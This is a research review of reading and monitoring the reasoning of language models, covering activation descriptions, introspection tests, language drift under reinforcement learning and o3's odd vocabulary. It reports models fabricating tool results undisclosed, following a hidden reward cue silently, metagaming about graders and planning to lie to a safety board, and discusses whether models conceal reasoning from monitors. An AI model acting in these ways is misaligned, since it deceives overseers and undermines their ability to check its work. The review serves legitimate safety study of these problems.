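A description of an activation is itself the output of a language model, and it can be wrong for some of the same reasons as reasoning text.

A reader can recover some of the text that produced the activations, so it may be inferring its answers from that text, as a person with the transcript would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this problem, called text inversion, as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The biography test avoids the problem by leaving the facts out of the prompt, and scores on it are low.

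The model that writes the descriptions may also fill gaps from its own knowledge. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that hardly changed during training. Claims about general themes were more often correct than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often correct than isolated ones. The researchers found these patterns in claims they could check against the text, and claims about the intentions of the model being described cannot be checked that way.

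A reader can also write fluently when the activation contains little or nothing relevant. Activation Oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%.

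To reduce false claims in the descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. They got better results by adding the reward only for a short final stage.

### Checking by reconstruction

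If a reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain information about the activation. That information might be in a hidden code rather than in the ordinary meaning of the words. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, which is good evidence against a hidden code.

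A high score still doesn't show that a description explains anything. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read activations from 12 consecutive positions. Copying the input can therefore get most of the reward, and that autoencoder's descriptions did quote long runs of the text. A reconstructor also adds its own knowledge to what a description provides. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's output starts as a layer's state after the reconstructor reads a fixed prompt containing the description. It may be able to infer much of the original activation from a broad hint about the topic.

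### Checking by prediction

A harder test is to use the descriptions to predict something that the reader was not trained on. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions apparently brought out information that the model had but could not state. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with either, so a stronger reader would not have needed the activations.

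They also built a hint test, in which they gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. In 438 cases the hint caused the model's mistake, since the model answered correctly without it. In another 438, the model made the same mistake with or without the hint. A judge had to use a description of the activation at the last square to decide which group each case belonged to. Performance improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but neither more training nor a better design improved it further.

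Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little of the information the judge needs. They cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that several methods of reading activations, including natural-language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Their suggestion is plausible, because the activations from a run with the hint do not necessarily show what would have happened without it.

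The descriptions were more useful for detecting invented facts. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge raised a false alarm on only about 1% of honest transcripts, but the detection rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare designs.

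As training continued, the autoencoder's reconstruction kept improving, but some predictions got worse. Its descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem and less informative about a book's period. Someone who looked only at the reconstruction score would miss this decline.

### Checking by steering

Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation:

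h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

This may show only that adding a vector for "mouse" makes a model write "mouse". A second experiment is more convincing. The user asked for an odd number, but a line in the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit included no instruction to choose an odd number, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose. However, the original behaviour was fragile,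 and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Agreement between unrelated methods also helps. In one case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph showed the same thing, with a feature for "ends in 91" already active while the model read the problem.

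### Whether models can report their own activations

If models could describe their own activations, there would be less need for separate tools to read them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether they can by changing a model's activations, so that he knew what a correct report would be. He recorded the activations on text in capital letters, subtracted those on a control text, and added the difference to the activations in a new conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

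With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives their false-alarm rate as about 0%. With these rates, a report of an injection is strong evidence, but a denial means little. If half of all trials contain an injection, the chance that there was one after the model says no is

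0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

Lindsey stresses that the model still usually fails and that it may make up further details, such as the injected thought feeling "overly intense". Noticing one injected concept is also much easier than describing a method. To report correctly how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to detect how several features combined, which this experiment does not test.

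Another of his experiments is relevant to edit tests. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's response where it did not belong, and the model later said the word was an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the response, the model accepted the word as intended. Some models can therefore use their earlier activations to distinguish their own words from inserted ones, at least some of the time. This contradicts Amii's statement that a restarted model cannot tell the difference.

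Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts. Both often detected the injection, and neither raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). With so few trials, the actual false-alarm rates could plausibly be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The models often named the wrong concept, which suggests that they can detect a disturbance without identifying it.

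The false-alarm rate can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at judging whether there had been an injection was 75.2% with no extra document in the prompt. Adding a document that supported the idea that models can introspect lowered accuracy to 37.9%, largely because the model then reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had no injection.

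Training can improve the reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which lightly fine-tuned models detected injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and named 71.2% of concepts that were not in their training. Such a model has learned to recognise one kind of interference, and its reports about ordinary computation may be no better.

Models in these tests may not be detecting changes to their activations specifically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) added trials that manipulated the prompt instead. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected some injections and gave very few false alarms on normal trials, matching Lindsey's results, but they also frequently reported manipulated prompts as injections. They failed to tell the two apart even when "prompt manipulation" was a separate answer option. Their success on the original test may therefore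 come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

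## Where the wording of reasoning text comes from

The verbalisers that Anthropic trained to describe activations kept the style of the Claude Opus 4.5 summaries they started from. Reasoning models get their style in much the same way, from people's writing and the reasoning text of earlier models. Reinforcement learning then changes that style, sometimes in ways nobody planned.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows most clearly what pretraining contributes. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example reasoning, so the model's only examples of reasoning came from its pretraining data. The reward depended only on getting the right answer and putting the reasoning between two markers. Accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

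R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person, much as textbooks do. It hardly used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and far more after step 8,000. An intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work.

Reinforcement learning can only reward words that a model already sometimes writes, so the phrase probably came from pretraining. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. This change may also explain the timing, since a model with more room has more opportunity to go back over its work.

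### Examples that people rewrote

DeepSeek built R1 to fix R1-Zero's poor readability, and R1 writes in a different style. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning text in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more text following these examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also discarded attempts with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. It trained R1 on the resulting examples before starting reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1's reinforcement learning differed from R1-Zero's only in an added reward for keeping to one language.

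R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero does because DeepSeek chose a first-person style for its reasoning. DeepSeek says users find this style more intuitive and engaging, and calls its motivation "primarily product-driven". It also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The "I" in R1's reasoning is therefore weak evidence about whether the network represents itself as a thinker.

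DeepSeek made more such decisions later in training. It collected about 600,000 more reasoning samples, leaving out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. For some other tasks, it asked a model to write reasoning in short, conversational paragraphs, starting from what the user needs. It then fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the full set of about 800,000 samples, so models from other companies, with different pretraining, learned the same style.

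DeepSeek now routinely trains models on the output of earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and programming, and then training the final model on text from these specialists. A habit that one model picks up by accident can pass to later models this way, unless someone filters it out.

### Mixed languages and the language reward

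R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single passage. Its pretraining data contained a lot of both, and reinforcement learning did not remove the mixing, because this training credits every token in a successful attempt equally. If the model happens to write the Chinese for "at least" in an English sentence and then gets the right answer, training makes the Chinese word more likely in that position. The reward doesn't favour the English word as long as later layers can use either one.

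For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a second reward, the share of words in the intended language:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words).

In an English text of 200 words, ten Chinese words lower the language reward from 1 to 0.95. A right answer earns 1, so using those ten words still increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. The language reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so an English word used with a private meaning scores as well as any other English word.

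DeepSeek tested how the language reward affects performance on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on R1's data. Without the reward, the model became less consistent in keeping to one language as training went on. With it, consistency remained stable, math results were about the same, and coding results were slightly worse. This is the main evidence for the common claim that making reasoning readable reduces performance, but it is weak because it comes from one small model and a slight loss on one coding benchmark.

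Results from other languages suggest that models drift towards the languages they know best. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning proceeds, reasoning reverts to the language that dominated pretraining, and performance in less common languages drops sharply. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had used. The model kept to the language of the question when it was English or Chinese, but not when it was Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu.

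The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. *Think Natively* (2025) trained two small models from the R1 family to be both accurate and consistent in language. The trained models answered correctly in the right language more often than the original models answered correctly in any language. However, the original models had no extra training, so this comparison doesn't show whether the same training without a language requirement would have raised accuracy further.

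DeepSeek later reported that it helped preserve language consistency in V3.2 by excluding the least probable tokens at each sampling step during training and applying the same exclusions when it updated the weights. A plausible reason is that a stray word in another language usually has a low probability, and training cannot reinforce a word that the model never samples.

### Length penalties and shorthand

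Long reasoning is expensive, so many developers also reward models for being brief. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One, by Arora and Zanette, lowers the reward for a correct answer according to the length of the attempt:

R = 1 − α × σ( (n − m) / s ),

where n is the number of tokens, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct attempts at the same question, α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Suppose that correct attempts average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, and that α is 0.2. A correct attempt of 800 tokens then earns 0.95, and one of 1,200 tokens earns 0.85.

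A model can save tokens by dropping small words, inventing abbreviations or leaving out unnecessary steps, and a length penalty treats these alike. Pressure to be brief doesn't have to produce denser language, because there are often many unnecessary steps to leave out. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) scaled rewards by length when training a 7-billion-parameter model. On four sets of maths problems, the model's reasoning was 28% to 65% shorter than after standard reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was about two to three points higher.

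DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included both a length penalty and a language reward, writes a kind of shorthand. In 2026 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn analysed its reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model begins in nearly complete sentences. As it goes on, it drops verbs and the spaces after commas, and uses forms of "to be" less often. It occasionally uses a Chinese word, which usually makes sense in context. These changes might suggest that the model is inventing a more efficient language to escape the length penalty.

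A new code of that kind should save tokens, but the abbreviations 1a3orn checked did not. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but its tokenizer uses one token for each full word and two for each abbreviation. "Cat" and "Bird" are one token each whether abbreviated or not. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

People save effort by writing or typing "Dg", which suggests that the model learned the habit from human notes. Spelling mistakes support this explanation. One model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道, roughly "nor do I know". The characters 到 and 道 are pronounced the same, and people who type Chinese phonetically can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it must have learned the error from text that somebody typed.

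These are good reasons to think the shorthand is imitation, but they don't rule out an effect of the length penalty. The 89-token version only restored the full words, so it tested the abbreviations but not the missing verbs, and leaving out "is" usually saves a token. The penalty may have made the model use a human note-taking style more often, including its useless abbreviations. DeepSeek trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker length penalty. Comparing the shorthand in the two models would help separate these explanations, although their training also differed in other ways.

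The analysis also covers only changes that make the wording more efficient. Words can shift in meaning without becoming more efficient, because nothing keeps their meanings fixed. 1a3orn considers this unlikely but accepts that the analysis did not address it. The usual counterexample is OpenAI's o3, which repeats odd words that no human note-taker would use.

### A theory of language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to prove when such drift can happen. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is here the same as outcome-based reinforcement learning.) They define a model's language drift as

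LD(π) = E_x [ Σ_(z,y) P(z, y | x) × ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ],

where x is a question, z a reasoning text and y an answer. P is the probability that people would write this text and answer, π is the probability that the model would, and E_x is the average over questions. The quantity in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bogdan and colleagues also used to measure the importance of a sentence.

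Take a case with only two possible texts. People write "so" half the time and "therefore" the other half. A model that writes "so" 90% of the time has a drift of

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

At 99.9%, the drift is 2.8. If the model never writes "therefore", the drift is infinite, even though every word the model writes is plain English. A model that writes exactly as people do half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, because it gives each human text at least half the probability that text has in human writing. Drift measures how much of human usage a model has lost, not how strange its text is.

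Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about this quantity. The first is that outcome-based reinforcement learning sets no upper limit on drift. The proof constructs a series of models that are increasingly likely to produce the reasoning text people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. The reward never falls, so the series counts as a valid training run. Real training makes small changes to an existing model, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely real training is to follow such a path. They acknowledge this and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from.

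Their second theorem is that fine-tuning on examples does limit how far a model's language can drift from human usage. A model that keeps getting better at predicting a fixed set of texts cannot move arbitrarily far from them, and those texts are a fixed distance from human usage. This limit is less reassuring if the examples come from an earlier model whose language had already drifted, because fine-tuning then holds the new model close to the drifted language.

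The third theorem has the most serious implications. It states that for any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher reward. From this, Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning text monitorable at the frontier without losing performance. The theorem is correct but does not support so strong a conclusion, because the drift it requires may have nothing to do with the reasoning text. Their measure splits into two parts:

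LD = (drift in the reasoning text) + (drift in the answers that follow a given text).

Suppose that people get the right answer 90% of the time whatever they write first, and that there is only one possible wrong answer. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do, but gets the right answer 99.99% of the time. Its drift is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0001) ≈ 0.60,

and all of it comes from the answers. If the model were right every time, its drift would be infinite without a single word of its reasoning having changed. The proof relies on exactly this fact, that a perfect model never gives the wrong answers people sometimes give.

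Sullivan and Koller reply that a change in the answers alone is still a change in language. On a problem that people nearly always get wrong, a model that wrote the usual faulty reasoning and then the right answer would have to be reading that reasoning in some new way. But the model could instead learn to write like the few people who get the problem right. This would also count as drift, because most people don't write like the best mathematicians, but the text might be clearer than before. Sullivan and Koller accept that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a useful gain in performance requires. A developer who gives up the last hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy may need hardly any.

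Developers often limit drift for a while by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's weight at only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the reference changed about 26 times over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek also reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. This is evidence of a trade-off between performance and staying close to earlier behaviour, though the penalty keeps the model close to an earlier model, not to human language.

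### Testing the theory on small models

The theorems only establish what is possible, so Sullivan and Koller also propose a cause. If a model can already do a task some of the time, reinforcement learning mostly makes its successful behaviour more frequent. If the model can't do the task at all, it has to find new behaviour, and they suggest that new ways of using language emerge as a side effect.

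To test this, they trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained each model five times by reinforcement learning and five times by fine-tuning on written solutions, for 30 runs in total. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and no previous training as assistants, so even school maths was hard for two of them.

The experiment used legibility as a stand-in for human usage as a whole, which is impossible to measure. The researchers cut each reasoning text at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed the fragments to three small chat models without the question. The chat models had to guess which answer the original model went on to give, right or wrong. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training read the fragments instead. The legibility figures below are the area under the curve of results across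 the cuts for reinforcement learning, minus the same area for fine-tuning. A negative figure means that reinforcement learning produced less legible text.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, last answer only | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy before training, first answers included | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
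| Legibility to chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The first two rows differ because the untrained models did not stop after answering. They invented and answered further questions, and the checker marked only the last answer. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, which accounts for about two-thirds of its improvement. As the hypothesis predicts, Qwen's reasoning did not become less legible, whereas the reasoning of Llama and Gemma, which had more to learn, did.

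The Llama and Gemma runs also became harder for one another to read than the fine-tuned runs were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, and that even a model with the same origin and training data might be an unreliable monitor. This would matter a lot if it held for large models.

An important confounding factor in the experiment is that all the fine-tuned runs of a model learned from the same written solutions, which set out each step in a regular format. That alone would make their text easier for one another to read, and for chat models trained on similar solutions. The models trained by reinforcement learning had only two worked examples in the prompt to copy. Their text may be less legible because it is less regular or leaves more of the calculation until the end, rather than because the words have changed meaning.

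It is also hard to tell drift from error in models this weak. In one of the Llama model's texts, the cost of a dog is confused with the cost of grooming it, and Sullivan and Koller read this as a change in what the words refer to. But Llama got more than three-quarters of the problems wrong after reinforcement learning, and a misreading of the question would produce the same text. Sullivan and Koller chose fine-tuned versions with similar accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show whether such examples are drift or error.

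The evidence for the prediction about novelty comes from comparing Qwen with two other models, which differ from it in pretraining as well as in skill. Sullivan and Koller point out that they used small models and a single dataset, and that they did not test the third theorem. They also found nothing as unreadable as the worst text from commercial models. They have shown that reinforcement learning made the reasoning of two small models harder to follow than fine-tuning did, on a task that was difficult for those models.

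### Why Claude's reasoning reads like ordinary English

Claude's reasoning text has generally read like ordinary, friendly English, which needs explaining if outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to make a model's language drift from standard English. The text even lacks the mild compression one would expect from a length penalty, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining".

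Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher who has worked on published studies of o3's reasoning, thinks Anthropic's training must have put pressure on the reasoning text, whether or not the company intended it. He thinks outcome-based reinforcement learning normally makes the meanings of words drift. He doesn't consider R1 a counterexample, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it specifically to fix the problems of R1-Zero. Readable text from Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok isn't evidence either way, since outsiders don't know what training shaped it.

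The researcher nostalgebraist considers o3 the exception. Models from many companies, including some more capable than o3, write reasoning much closer to ordinary English. Perhaps a model that can already reason readably when reinforcement learning starts will usually keep doing so. 1a3orn largely agrees, and stresses the training just before reinforcement learning, in which developers often use reasoning text from their previous models. Nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's position is hard to test. If unreadable text counts as confirmation and readable text counts only as a sign of hidden pressure, no observation about a closed model could be evidence against it.

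Both sides appeal to what Anthropic has disclosed. According to nostalgebraist, the company said it had directly rewarded or penalised reasoning text until recently, but not for Claude 4.5 and later models, which had only learned from the reasoning text of earlier ones. The newer models' reasoning was no less readable, so learning from earlier models' text seemed to be enough to keep it readable.

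Later disclosures weaken this argument. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* brings together several cases in which the system that assigned rewards could see the reasoning text:

- In training Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the text in about 8% of episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
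- A separate, earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- Claude Opus 4's reasoning text was also visible to the system, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

At least some models after Claude 4.5 were therefore subject to such pressure. But a grader that receives the reasoning doesn't necessarily reward good English. As nostalgebraist points out, a grader that received the reasoning by accident had no instructions about what to do with it. It might have given higher scores to polite, orderly text, or the style might have had little effect on its scores.

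Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that these accidents were not the main influence. He thinks that Claude does not sharply separate its reasoning from its answers and sometimes thinks in the answer itself, so training that rewards a certain kind of answer also affects the reasoning. This is plausible because the same weights produce both. However, Greenblatt was explaining why Claude seems to put less of its reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, and the same effect may or may not explain Claude's readable style.

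In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Schoen could interpret this as drift that earlier pressure had held back, while nostalgebraist could see it as a modest change in text that still started out readable and largely stayed that way.

DeepSeek's test of its language reward is more informative because it changed one thing at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned from R1's cleaned-up examples, so it had the kind of good starting point that nostalgebraist and 1a3orn have in mind. Its language still became more mixed during reinforcement learning unless DeepSeek rewarded consistency. Anthropic could test whether a good starting point is enough to keep the meanings of words stable in a model as large as Claude by training two copies from the same starting point and hiding the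 reasoning text of only one from the reward system.

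## What the strange words in raw reasoning text do

The raw reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 is often in clipped English, but it can turn into strings of words with no obvious connection to the task. One passage, about how people will check the model's work, includes the suggestion that they may "rely on our tests only; but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". It then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. The passage comes from a 2025 paper on scheming by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

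The paper also measures how unusual the vocabulary is. For each word w, it compares o3's reasoning with ordinary text from the web:

ratio = (share of w in the reasoning text) / (share of w in web text).

The ratio for "marinade" was 8,344 on science questions and 6,943 on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If "marinade" made up one in ten million words on the web (an invented figure), o3 would write it about once every 1,200 words on the science questions. The ratio for "overshadow" reached about 60,000.

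A few long loops can account for much of a word's total. One reader of the published transcripts found that, in a single test, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came from one phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". The ratios are still good evidence that the words are common, but a small difference between two kinds of task may mean nothing.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of the strange words, several of which may operate at once. For some of these causes, 1a3orn predicts how deleting the words would affect o3's performance.

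### A more efficient language

A model may start using an English word in a slightly different sense. If the new sense helps it reach right answers, reinforcement learning strengthens that use, and the meaning can shift further. 1a3orn's example is "watchers", which o3 uses for people who might be reading its reasoning. If such words help the model reach right answers, deleting them should lower its performance a great deal.

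*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, has the best evidence of changing meanings. *Metagaming* is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In five test scenarios, they counted how often "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the story. The model rarely used these words early on. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to outside graders or overseers.

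Comparing word frequencies is a poor way to find such changes, because a word like "watchers" looks normal in a sentence about being watched. The researchers had to read a lot of reasoning text to find these terms. Another such term is "Redwood", which the model wrote more often than "OpenAI" in the five scenarios. METR had noted that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to Redwood Research. According to the metagaming post, the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so this may not be a mistake about who ran the test.

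Part of the measured change could come from a change of topic. The model came to reason more about grading, so a word like "reward" would refer to grading more often even if its meaning stayed the same. This explanation is less convincing for "aggregator" and "Redwood", whose ordinary meanings are further from the way the model uses them.

Even where a meaning has changed, the new one may not be more efficient. The repetitive loops certainly don't look efficient. A word that the model is 99% likely to repeat carries only about 0.015 bits. 1a3orn suggests a further test, which is whether the strange words follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as words in human languages do. Under this law, the frequency of the word with rank r is roughly

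f(r) = C / (r + b)^a,

where a, b and C are constants. But text typed at random also comes close to this pattern, so passing the test would be weak evidence of a language.

### Accidental by-products of training

Training credits every token in a successful attempt, so it can also strengthen habits that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. If o3 happened to repeat a word after some good reasoning, training would strengthen the repetition along with the reasoning.

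A simplified case shows when this can happen. Suppose that a single weight controls how often the model falls into repetition, and that it does so in a share q of its attempts at a question. Let s be the success rate over all attempts, and s_r the rate in attempts with repetition. On average, training changes the weight in proportion to

q × (s_r − s).

Suppose repetition occurs in 10% of attempts, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 50% of all attempts. Multiplying the frequency of repetition by the difference in success rates gives 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.01. Because the result is positive, repetition becomes more common, even if it doesn't help. On a hard question, longer attempts may be more likely both to succeed and to contain repetition.

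Meta saw something like this while training CWM, an open-weight coding model. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Schoen quotes the company's report that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer at first, but can increase later, when training reinforces some successful attempts that contain it.

If the words are pure by-products, deleting them should make little or no difference. Arun Jose, who has also studied unreadable reasoning, expects performance to drop slightly. He suggests that the words' meanings may play no part in the reasoning, but that the words may still give the network extra passes to compute, much as filler tokens do.

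OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a verbal habit can spread from one model to the next. Some OpenAI models mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI traced the habit partly to a reward signal that favoured such words, and also found many examples containing them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the "Nerdy" personality setting associated with them. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data. The case is only partly comparable to o3's use of "marinade", because nobody has identified a reward that favoured that word.

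### Clearing the context

A model's recent text strongly influences what it writes next, so a model that has gone over the same failed approach several times may be less likely to try another. A long run of nonsense would push the old reasoning further back in the text and might make a new approach more likely. In one of 1a3orn's examples, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returns to the question.

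On this hypothesis, the words should come in large blocks, and deleting them should lower performance somewhat. The loss might appear only when the model gets several attempts. Suppose that a model always solves one of two problems and never the other because it is stuck on a single approach. Another model varies its approach and solves each problem half the time. Both are right 50% of the time on a single attempt. But the chance that the second model solves a given problem at least once in ten independent attempts is

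1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%,

while the first model still solves only one of the two. A test of this hypothesis should therefore measure success over several attempts as well as on one.

The loops come in blocks, and o3 sometimes starts afresh after one. But it also uses "vantage" or "illusions" just once in otherwise normal sentences, where the word would do little to clear anything. Nostalgebraist has also seen the exact words "Ok I'm going insane" in other reasoning by o3, so this may be a stock phrase that the model has learned to write after a loop.

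### Deliberate concealment

The most worrying possibility is that a model writes strangely so that people cannot follow its reasoning. 1a3orn doesn't say what deleting the strange words would do if this were true. The hypothesis makes no clear prediction either, because deleting them would hurt performance if they carried hidden reasoning but not if they only served to confuse readers.

"Marinade" was about 20% more frequent, relative to web text, on the science questions than on the alignment tests. This is evidence against the idea that the model uses strange words to hide its reasoning, because it should then use them most on the alignment tests, where it would have more to hide. A model could in principle use the same odd words everywhere so that their presence would reveal nothing, but this would take a very consistent strategy, and there is no independent evidence of one.

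If o3's vocabulary is meant to hide its intentions, it does not hide them very well. The same reasoning text also contains incriminating plans in plain words. In one scenario from OpenAI's metagaming post, the model considers giving a safety board a false copy of its answers, infers that the board can't check, and writes "So we can lie". *Monitoring Monitorability* found o3 about as monitorable as o4-mini and Kimi K2, as the post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* points out, although o3-mini did better than all three.

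1a3orn also sees no way for a model to learn concealment unless developers adjust its behaviour based on the content of its reasoning text. OpenAI did fine-tune o3 on example reasoning during safety training, but this differs from penalising the model for revealing a bad plan.

### Random drift and conflicting habits

Words may also change with no benefit. If the reward doesn't depend on wording, small random changes can add up, as they do in the speech of an isolated community. Sullivan and Koller's theorems allow for such drift but don't show how much to expect.

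If the strange words came from drift, deleting one could still do as much damage as deleting any other important word, once later reasoning depends on its new meaning. But training the model to use ordinary English instead should not hurt its performance, because the new word was never better. 1a3orn believes that requiring ordinary language does hurt performance somewhat, and concludes that drift is probably not the whole explanation. But the slight loss in DeepSeek's test of its language reward is too little evidence to rule drift out.

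If drift is random, separate training runs should also develop different vocabularies, but the runs in Sullivan and Koller's experiment are only weak evidence of this. Sullivan and Koller also cite earlier work by Lazaridou and colleagues, in which word meanings shifted as small language models learned to play communication games. Reinforcement learning can therefore change what words mean, at least when the reward depends on communication between models.

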